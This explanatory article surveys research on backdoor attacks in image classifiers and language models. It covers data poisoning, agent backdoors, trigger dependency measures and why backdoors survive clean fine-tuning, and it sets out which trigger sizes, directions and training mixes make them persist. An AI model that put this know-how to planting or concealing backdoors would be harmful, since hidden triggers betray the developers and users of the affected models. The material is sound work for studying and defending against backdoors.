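# How strongly a model relies on a backdoor trigger, and whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

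## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean for a decision to depend on the trigger?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. An attacker who knows the trigger can switch the behaviour on at will, but an owner who does not know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour, because people test models on ordinary inputs. The behaviour the attacker wants is called the target. In an image classifier, the target is usually one class label. In a language model, it may be a wrong answer or, if the model operates software tools, a harmful command.

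*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a backdoor with a red square. The attacker pastes the square onto a small fraction of the training images, whatever they show, and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on the resulting dataset still labels a photograph of a horse "horse", but it labels the same photograph "dog" when the red square is added.

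Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example from language models. A small model is trained to answer questions about capital cities, and the people asking often include a guess. For example, someone asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito. The normal training examples pair such a question with the right answer, Lima. The poisoned examples put a short phrase, the trigger, before the question and give an answer that agrees with the guess. The trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. Finding the phrase by trial and error is nearly impossible, since the vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and a trigger can be several tokens long.

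Much of the later work on backdoors in neural networks builds on *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The customer usually chooses the network's design, so an attacker can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the output. The attacker has to fit both functions into the weights of one ordinary network. *BadNets* showed that poisoning the training data is enough to do this. In a classifier of American road signs, the model labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was between 87% and 90%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90% for a model trained without poisoned data. When Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that were active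 only when the trigger was present.

### Two ways in

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data, or through someone who tampers with the model itself before others use it.

An attacker poisons the data by slipping altered examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. The poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker has altered. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "clean-label" attacks, which alter an image but keep its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

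Even a low poisoning rate can backdoor a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of poisoned documents the attack needed hardly changed as the models and datasets grew. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, gave that number as 250 for a simple backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoning rates as low as 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. After several stages of clean training, the agent poisoned at that rate still produced the target on 1.4% of triggered prompts, and never on the same tasks without the trigger.

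An attacker who controls the model has more freedom. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that an attacker who controls training can adjust the trigger and the weights together. Gu and colleagues described two situations in which an attacker could have this control. In the first, a customer might pay an outside firm to train a model and accept it after checking its accuracy on held-out data, which would not expose the backdoor because the data contain no trigger. In the second, a user might download a finished model from a public repository and adapt it to their own task.

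Developers now routinely adapt other people's models, including for commercial products. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. (The paper does not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.) The attacker in the paper's experiments knows roughly what the downstream developer will use the model for, but never sees the developer's data and has no control over the model after its release. The backdoor is therefore of little use to the attacker unless it survives further training that someone else controls. Much the same is true of backdoors planted through poisoned pretraining data, because developers nearly always train a language model further after pretraining.

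### What further training does to a model

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is. For classifiers and language models, the loss on an example is usually the negative log-probability of the right answer, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in parameter space along which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

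$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, best known as LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it, so the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. People who adapt image models often retrain only the last few layers.

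Clean fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that contain no trigger, whether as a defence or to adapt the model to a new task. There is good reason to expect it to erase a backdoor, because each update follows the gradient of the loss on clean examples. The parameters keep changing while nothing reinforces the response to the trigger, and networks often lose abilities that further training doesn't reinforce. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, expect the clean objective to dilute or overwrite what the model learned about the trigger.

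Some experiments support this. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that either ordinary fine-tuning or a modified version of it easily removed every image backdoor in its tests. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), fine-tuning language models on a thousand or so product reviews left most triggers as effective as before, but they weakened as the number of reviews rose towards 512,000. Repeating the same reviews for up to 25 passes weakened the triggers much less, so the variety of the clean data may matter more than the number of training steps.

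The argument for erasure is incomplete, though, because training without the trigger also means the model's response to it is never corrected. No clean example penalises the output "dog" on a picture of a horse with a red square, because the data contains no such picture. Any damage clean fine-tuning does to the backdoor is therefore a side effect.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues took their backdoored classifier of American signs and retrained its last layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The attacker's aim was to cause errors. The new model got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, a sticker. A model retrained from a clean American classifier got 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker itself accounts for only a little of the drop. The backdoor had weakened but survived. This was an easy test to survive, because the neurons that responded to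 the trigger were in a layer that the retraining didn't change.

### Measuring a backdoor

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t\right]$$

For classifiers, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) computes the attack success rate only over inputs that do not already belong to the target class. Otherwise every correctly classified picture of a dog would count as a success for an attack whose target is "dog".

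The false triggering rate is the same share with the trigger left out:

$$\mathrm{FTR} = \Pr\left[f(x) = t\right]$$

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Persistence is how well the backdoor survives later training. Cui and colleagues measure it by dividing the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning by the ASR when the attacker released the model. Zhan and colleagues report the ASR after fine-tuning directly.

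The following invented numbers describe four image classifiers with ten equally common classes. The ASR and the false triggering rate exclude images of the target class.

| Model | ASR | False triggering rate | Clean accuracy | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: selective backdoor | 98% | 1% | 92% | 49% | 50% |
| B: weak backdoor | 40% | 1% | 92% | 38% | 95% |
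| C: always outputs the target | 100% | 100% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| D: no backdoor | 1% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 100% |

Persistence is a ratio, so it should be reported with its starting value. B has nearly twice the persistence of A, but A is still more dangerous after fine-tuning. D has perfect persistence, but it had essentially no reliance on the trigger to begin with.

BadEdit, one of the attacks that Cui and colleagues tested, writes a backdoor directly into a language model's weights. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% at release and 54% after a round of clean fine-tuning, for a persistence score of 100%. Their own attack also scored 100%, with an ASR of 100% before and after fine-tuning. Their measures do not include a false triggering rate, so the scores don't show how much of BadEdit's 54% was due to the trigger.

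The same experiment shows that a backdoor's initial ASR doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive fine-tuning. On another model, with a billion parameters, the ASR of a plain data-poisoning attack fell from 87% to 4%, while BadEdit's went from 49% to 53%.

### Dependency as a contrast

Model C has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) but no backdoor in any useful sense, because it outputs "dog" for a horse with or without the red square. To find out whether the trigger is responsible for a decision, we have to remove the trigger and keep everything else the same.

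That comparison is what decision dependency means: how far the model's choice of the target is due to the trigger, judged on the same input with and without it. The crudest way to put a number on it is to count. For each input, score 1 if the model gives the target with the trigger and 0 if it does not, then subtract the score for the untriggered version. The average over all inputs is

$$\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FTR}$$

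provided both rates use the same inputs. That gives 97 percentage points for A, 39 for B, and zero for C and D.

Counting throws away how firmly the model chose. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.01 on a clean input. In one version of the model the trigger raises this to 0.6, in another to 0.9999. Both count as successes. A finer measure compares log-odds:

$$D(x) = \log\frac{p(t \mid T(x))}{1 - p(t \mid T(x))} - \log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{1 - p(t \mid x)}$$

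Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the target on input $x$. On this scale the dependency is 5.0 in the weaker version and 13.8 in the stronger one. The stronger version should be more likely to survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning has to change the model much more before its choice flips. Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% may therefore differ greatly in how well they survive fine-tuning.

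Zhan and colleagues found something close to model C in their experiments with coding agents, which are language models that fix software by running tools. They trained several variants of one attack, each without part of the training objective. Two of the variants produced the target on 99% and 87% of clean inputs, and both fell to an ASR of zero within the developer's first pass over the clean data, while the original backdoor kept an ASR of 20%. Yet the 87% variant had scored higher than the original on "backdoor strength". Zhan and colleagues compute this measure from triggered inputs alone, so it cannot show that the trigger has stopped mattering.

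The collapse makes sense because a model that gives the target on clean inputs makes mistakes that clean fine-tuning corrects at once, whereas a selective backdoor is not exposed to this correction. The evidence is not conclusive, because in both variants the clean-training gradient also pointed against the backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

A high ASR can also mislead when the trigger is a style. In some attacks on text classifiers, the attacker rewrites the sentence in a particular style, such as verse or the manner of the Bible. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested such triggers on unpoisoned models and measured "success" rates of 79% to 91%. When the trigger was an inserted word, unpoisoned models gave the target label only 8% to 9% of the time. Shen and colleagues found two reasons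 for the high rates with style triggers. Rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, which a classifier may well get wrong. It can also change a sentence's meaning so that the target label is correct.

Their remedy is to subtract the ASR of a clean model from the ASR of the poisoned one, on the same triggered inputs. With verse as the trigger on a hate-speech dataset, the difference was 1.5 percentage points for BERT, a standard language model of the time. With an inserted word on a film-review dataset, it was 91 points. Some image attacks need the same correction. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses triggers computed to push a classifier towards the target. These triggers worked on 41% to 76% of images even with clean classifiers, and poisoning raised this to between 82% and 97%.

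Shen and colleagues compare different models on the same input, whereas decision dependency compares one model's outputs with and without the trigger. Both comparisons are worth doing, because a model can depend strongly on a feature even if no attacker planted that response. Khaddaj and colleagues note that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, tend to output "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Comparing outputs with and without the ball would correctly show strong dependency, but the classifiers learned this response from clean data. This matters for persistence, since fine-tuning on clean data may continue to teach the response.

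### One idea, several names

Papers on backdoors call the link between trigger and target an association, a mapping or a coupling, and several refer to its "strength". They use these words for quantities that differ, sometimes greatly.

Khaddaj and colleagues define feature strength, roughly, as how much one more poisoned training example changes the model's output on triggered inputs. This measures a rate of learning, so it can be close to zero even when the backdoor works well. In one of their experiments, with 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger cut accuracy from 87% to 13%, but the measured feature strength was almost zero because the models had already trained on so many poisoned examples that another one made almost no difference.

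Zhan and colleagues define backdoor strength as minus the logarithm of the backdoor loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the target on triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues had earlier used the term for the factor $k$ by which they multiplied the weights leading into their trigger neurons. Raising $k$ from 1 to 20 lowered the Swedish traffic-sign model's accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs.

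*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study, defines trigger strength as the size of the trigger in the input, comparable to how boldly one paints the red square. As the attacker makes the training trigger larger, the classifier's alignment with it rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero, so a stronger trigger can leave the model depending on it less.

So evidence about one of these strengths does not necessarily apply to the others. The most direct evidence on survival comes from Zhan and colleagues, who built variants of one backdoored coding model and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. They kept gradient compatibility, a measure of whether clean training reinforces or erodes the backdoor, roughly constant. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 23% for the variants with the lowest backdoor strength and up to 95% for those with the highest. This result concerns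 the loss on triggered inputs, for one kind of agent and one target. People often make a broader claim about both image classifiers and language models, that the more a model's decision depends on the trigger, the better the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

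## Why do models come to rely on a trigger?

Training makes a model rely on whichever input features lower its loss. The trigger is one feature among many, and using it lowers the loss only a little if the other features already predict the labels.

In the usual attack, the attacker adds a red square to a picture of a horse and labels it "dog". The training set also contains many ordinary horses labelled "horse", so the square, not the animal, predicts the wrong label. If the attacker instead adds the square to a picture of a dog and leaves the label alone, the model can predict the label from the dog without relying on the square.

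*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) compared poisoned images with wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images were enough for a very effective attack. When the labels were correct, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class (1,250 images).

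They then made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small changes to the pixels that raised the loss $L$ of a separately trained classifier as far as possible:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change so that a person would still agree with the label. With these altered images, 75 poisoned examples gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes.

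Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger, it was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network was relying on the trigger to fit these images and had learned little about their contents. When every training image of the target class carried the trigger, the model misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was absent. This is a problem for the attacker because an ordinary accuracy test would expose the dependency.

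Making images harder to classify helps the attacker only up to a point. A little random noise made the attack more effective, but heavy noise made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise wipes out the ordinary features, so the model learns to use the trigger only when those features are missing. The attack then fails because at test time the trigger has to outweigh the features of a clear horse. Pixel changes computed against a classifier instead add features of a wrong class, so the model learns to follow the trigger despite contrary evidence.

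Models can come to rely somewhat on a trigger even when they don't need it. Khaddaj and colleagues repeated both versions of the attack with a different network and 5% of the data poisoned. When the poisoned images were correctly labelled and otherwise unaltered, the trigger still cut accuracy from 87% to 72%. With the harder images, it cut accuracy to 42%.

### Clean examples can point to the trigger

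How much a model comes to rely on a trigger also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) started with a small network that already recognised handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried it in training. The network labelled 9.8% of these images as 7.

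Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, raised that figure to 60.5%. The network labelled at most 0.3% of test digits as 7 when they had no patch. The effect of the extra data depended on which digits it contained, since another 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the figure to 6.2%.

In the first training set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could fit the data by treating the shapes of those digits as signs of a 7 and giving the patch little weight. Ordinary images of those digits rule out that solution, because the patch is then the only feature that separates them from the patched images.

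Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model can sometimes pick up a behavior from such data if another copy of the same model wrote it. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and neither did replacing the 100,000 added lists with general instruction data.

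They account for this with a regression model that has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger. It predicts how much of the habit appears when the trigger turns up in an unrelated conversation, as a fraction $L$ of the full effect:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Regularisation, the pressure to stay close to the original model, holds back the weight on the task with strength $a$ and the weight on the trigger with strength $c$. Since a name is a small part of each example, $c$ is much larger than $a$, and without clean data the model learns the habit as part of the task. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03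 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind.

The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It predicts that $L$ stays near zero unless the training data includes clean examples, however many poisoned ones there are. But another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behavior from 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and in one run it answered in German to 74% of prompts mentioning Michael.

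In all these experiments, the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training set. Clean fine-tuning comes later and uses data that doesn't link the trigger to the target, so these results don't imply that it would strengthen a backdoor.

### What each poisoned example adds

Khaddaj and colleagues' definition of feature strength describes how the response to a trigger builds up. Let $g(k)$ be the average output on triggered examples when exactly $k$ examples in the training set contain the trigger. The average runs over many models and covers only examples that the models did not train on. The output here is a margin: how far the model favours the target over the other labels. The strength of the trigger at $k$ is the change that one more poisoned example makes:

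$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Adding up the strengths from zero to the full number of poisoned examples, $p$, gives the total effect of the poisoning:

$$g(p) - g(0) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s(k)$$

For example, if the margin on triggered images is −4 without poisoning and 6 with 500 poisoned images, the average strength is 0.02 per image. An effective attack must therefore have a high strength at some point as poisoned images are added, but not necessarily once all of them have been added.

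To estimate the curve, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, but the number varied by a dozen or two by chance, so they could group the models by this number, $k$, and average the outputs within each group. They needed so many models because one image among 25,000 changes the output far less than the ordinary differences between training runs do.

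The margin on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images, $k$, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. More poisoned images strengthened the model's response to the square without otherwise changing its behaviour, at least over the narrow range of $k$ that random halves provide.

Khaddaj and colleagues found near-zero strength in their experiment with 5% of the data poisoned because they measured it where the curve had levelled off. The slope reappeared when they trained on random 30% subsets instead of halves. They use this slope to pick out poisoned examples, so the levelling off was a practical problem for them.

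### Models usually fit poisoned examples early

Models tend to learn the trigger quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and compared the training loss on poisoned and clean images. The loss on the poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs (passes through the data) for all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs for six of them. A higher poisoning rate made it fall even faster.

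A network has much less to learn about a trigger than about an ordinary class. The trigger usually looks much the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label, while an ordinary class contains both easy examples and hard ones that take time to learn.

Li and colleagues also conclude that models learn stronger attacks faster, but their results support this only loosely. Of the three attacks that took longer than two epochs to learn, one had a distinctly lower ASR, at 89%, but the other two had ASRs above 99%, about the same as the fast ones. Wu and colleagues found the same general pattern in their benchmark, but in some *BadNets* cases the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the attack worked very well on test images. A backdoor can therefore form without the low early loss that commonly accompanies it.

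A model that learns the trigger early can come to rely mostly on it rather than on the image's other features. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the model's log-odds for the correct label has size $1 - p$. Once the trigger has brought $p$ to 0.99, this gradient is only a hundredth as large as for an example that the model gets completely wrong. That leaves little gradient for learning the other features. Clarke and colleagues connect their results to research on this effect, called gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned one predictive feature largely stops learning others.

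The fading gradient also limits how much weight the model gives the trigger, because once the model fits the poisoned examples well, further training does little to strengthen its response to the trigger.

### A larger trigger can produce a weaker dependency

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* shows, in a model simple enough to solve, that a larger training trigger can leave a classifier relying less on the trigger.

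Each input from the target class is a fixed vector $\mu$ plus random Gaussian noise, and each input from the other class is $-\mu$ plus the same kind of noise. The attacker takes some inputs from the other class, adds a trigger $a\,v$ to them, and relabels them as the target class, so that poisoned inputs make up a share $\phi$ of the training set. The vector $v$ has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, and $a$ is the trigger's size. A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $\theta \cdot x$ and chooses the target class when the score is positive. The analysis assumes that the trigger's direction is essentially unrelated to the difference between the classes, as it would be for a small patch in the corner of an image.

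The quantity of interest is the trigger alignment $h = v \cdot \theta$, the weight that the trained classifier gives to the trigger's direction. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the average alignment is

$$h(a) = \frac{A\,a}{B + C\,a^2}$$

with

$$A = \phi\,q\,(1 + 2(1-\phi)m), \qquad B = 1 + m, \qquad C = \phi\,q\,(1 + (1-\phi)m)$$

The numbers $m$ and $q$ describe how readily the classifier can put weight on the class difference and the trigger, respectively. In the paper's notation they are $\tau g_{\mu\mu}$ and $\tau g_{vv}$, and neither depends on $a$. When the trigger is small, the term $C a^2$ hardly matters and the alignment grows in proportion to $a$. The alignment peaks at $a = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls, shrinking in proportion to $1/a$ once the trigger is large enough for $C a^2$ to dominate.

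With a poisoning rate of 0.05 and $m = q = 1$, we get $A = 0.145$, $B = 2$ and $C = 0.0975$. The alignment peaks at about 0.16 near $a = 4.5$, and is about 0.07 at both $a = 1$ and $a = 20$. The classifier therefore gives about the same weight to a trigger of size 20 as to one of size 1.

Under logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score of an example labelled as the target, the size of the gradient is $1/(1 + e^{z})$. This is 0.5 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at a score of 5. Adding 5 to the score takes an alignment of 2.5 with a trigger of size 2, but only 0.25 with a trigger of size 20. With the larger trigger, the classifier therefore reaches the flat part of the loss while its alignment is still small, and regularisation discourages further increases. The paper proves that under logistic loss, as the trigger size $a$ grows, the alignment falls towards zero at least about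 as fast as $(\log a)/a$.

Squared loss has no flat part because it penalises scores that overshoot the label as well as those that fall short. But a larger trigger still needs less weight to reach the label, so the result is similar.

### Trigger size and dependency are separate quantities

In a linear model, adding a trigger of size $b$ at test time changes the score by $b\,h$. With logistic loss, the score is the log-odds of the target, so $b\,h$ equals $D(x)$, the log-odds measure of decision dependency. The attacker chooses $b$ after training, but the trained weights determine $h$.

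The next table continues the worked example with the score of an average input from the other class after the attacker adds the trigger at test time. A positive score means the classifier chooses the target. Without the trigger, the score is between −0.45 and −0.49 in all three rows, calculated using the paper's companion formula for the weight on the ordinary class difference.

| Trigger size in training | Alignment $h$ | Score with a test trigger of size 5 | Score with a test trigger of the training size |
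|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | +0.35 | +0.27 |
| 20 | 0.07 | −0.13 | +0.93 |

If the test trigger has a fixed size, only the middle training size produces a working backdoor. If the attacker can match the test trigger to the training size, the attack keeps improving as the trigger grows, even though the alignment falls to less than half its peak. The high ASR in the last row comes more from the size of the trigger than from the weight the model gives it.

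Attackers often face a limit on the trigger at test time. A sticker on a road sign can only be so big, for instance, while a poisoned training image can contain anything. The tighter limit can also be in training. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues trained with a faint trigger, to keep the poisoned images inconspicuous, and tested with both that trigger and a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the visible one raised it to essentially 100%. The model was the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from making the test trigger more visible.

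The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on the trigger size. In the worked example, raising the rate from 5% to 20% triples the alignment at $a = 1$, from 0.07 to 0.22, but leaves it at 0.07 for $a = 20$. The peak alignment roughly doubles to 0.31 and shifts down to $a = 2.4$. With very large triggers, a higher poisoning rate can slightly lower the alignment.

The trigger's direction matters as well. If clean inputs have variance $s^2$ along the trigger's direction, then

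$$q = \frac{\tau}{\lambda + \tau s^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation and $\tau$ is a positive constant that depends on the data and the regularisation. A smaller variance gives a larger $q$, and therefore a larger alignment at every trigger size. Weight along a direction in which clean inputs vary a lot adds noise to their scores, and training works against that. Along a direction in which they hardly vary, the weight costs almost nothing. Cutting $q$ from 1 to 0.25 in the worked example halves the peak, to 0.08, and moves it out to $a = 9$.

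### Does the peak appear in real networks?

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also reports a test with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. The trigger brightened a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner, and the poisoning rate was 5%. The trigger's size took twenty values between 0 and 1.5 in training but was always 0.5 in testing. At size 0.5, it raised each colour value in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each setting had 25 training runs with different splits of the data.

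As the training trigger grew, the ASR rose and then fell, while clean accuracy rose. Both results matched the theory, in which clean accuracy improves because poisoned examples that are easy to fit interfere less with learning the ordinary classes. Another experiment kept both triggers at 0.5 and varied their direction. The attack worked best in directions where the images vary little.

This supports the prediction about the ASR more firmly than the explanation for it. ResNet-18 is not a linear model, and its ASR could instead decline because a network trained on bold patches learns to detect bold patches specifically and responds less to faint ones. Two classes and one architecture are also a narrow basis for a claim about networks in general.

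Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse what changes when a network can build a detector for the trigger. They add one squared term to a linear classifier:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

Without the squared term, poisoning a small fraction $\pi$ of one class tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi a$. A triggered input lies a distance $a$ along the trigger direction, so its score changes in proportion to $\pi a^2$. With the squared term, the direction $u$ can line up with the trigger. Poisoning then makes the size of $\beta$ proportional to $\pi a^2$, and the squared feature of a triggered input is about $a^2$, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi a^4$.

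If an attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, keeping the same ASR requires a trigger 10 times as large on the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as large with the detector. On simulated data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class with a trigger of size 1 gave an ASR of 97% with the detector and 15% without it. In tests on several datasets, real networks that could learn new features also needed smaller triggers than networks with frozen features, at every poisoning rate.

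The analysis gives $u$ the ideal direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained every parameter by gradient descent, the match with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the best possible.

Their ASR rises with the size of the trigger and levels off just below 100%, without a peak. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they use the same trigger in training and at test time, as in the last column of the table. The coefficient $\beta$ eventually shrinks as the trigger grows, at least as fast as $1/a^2$, so in their model too, a very large trigger leaves less of a detector in the weights.

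The mathematics of both papers favours triggers along directions in which the data vary little. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required size of a trigger along a direction $v$ is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs within a class. This quantity is largest where the data vary least, so the trigger can be smallest there. The papers seem to disagree because Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger can be smaller along directions in which the data vary a lot, which contradicts their formula.

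Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a possible reason why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the training set, as Souly and colleagues found. The result explains only part of this finding. If the training set grows from 6 to 260 billion tokens and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poison becomes about 43 times rarer. By Seddik and Seddik's formula, the trigger would still have to be about 2.6 times as large, compared with 6.6 times for a linear model.

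## Why does fine-tuning erase some backdoors and leave others?

Clean fine-tuning affects a backdoor only as a side effect. For a single small training step, a short calculation predicts whether the step strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

### One step of clean training

Let $L_b(\theta)$ be the backdoor loss, measured on triggered inputs, and $L_c(\theta)$ the loss on the clean training data. Call their gradients $g_b$ and $g_c$. If the parameters change by a small amount $d$, the backdoor loss changes by about $g_b \cdot d$. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line over a short distance. A clean training step follows only the clean gradient, so $d = -\eta\, g_c$, and at the new parameters $\theta'$

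$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

The dot product $g_b \cdot g_c$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the same step weakens the backdoor. It is zero if clean training only moves parameters that the backdoor doesn't use.

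Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used this approximation to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor in a language model. Zhan and colleagues use it to define two properties of a backdoored model before the developer starts training. Backdoor strength describes the starting point:

$$S = -\log L_b(\theta)$$

(They add a tiny constant to the loss to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Gradient compatibility describes the direction in which clean training first pushes the backdoor:

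$$C = \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|}$$

Dividing the dot product of the two gradients by the length of $g_b$ gives $C$, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor-loss gradient $g_b$. The predicted change in the backdoor loss is then $-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,C$.

Attackers can arrange for clean training to help them. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which language models behave well until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The fine-tuning brings out bad behaviour that the attacker prepared in advance.

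The dot product can be broken down further. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, study how learning one token changes a language model's prediction of another. Applied to a backdoor, their formula for the change in the target's log-probability after one step on a clean example is

$$\Delta \log p \approx \eta\; e_b^{\top} K\, e_c$$

Here $e_c$ is the gap between the correct token and the model's predicted probabilities on the clean example, and $e_b$ is the same gap for the target token on a triggered input. The matrix $K$ measures how much a parameter change that alters the model's scores on one input also alters its scores on the other. Clean training therefore has little effect on the backdoor if the model already predicts the clean examples well, because $e_c$ is then close to zero. It also has little effect if the model uses different parameters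 for clean and triggered inputs, which makes $K$ small.

### Why strength works like a margin

Suppose the model has only two options on a triggered input, the target and the normal answer. Let the margin $m$ be the log-odds of the target, so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad L_b = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

In this simple case, when $m$ is well above zero, $L_b$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so the backdoor strength $S$ is close to the target's margin $m$.

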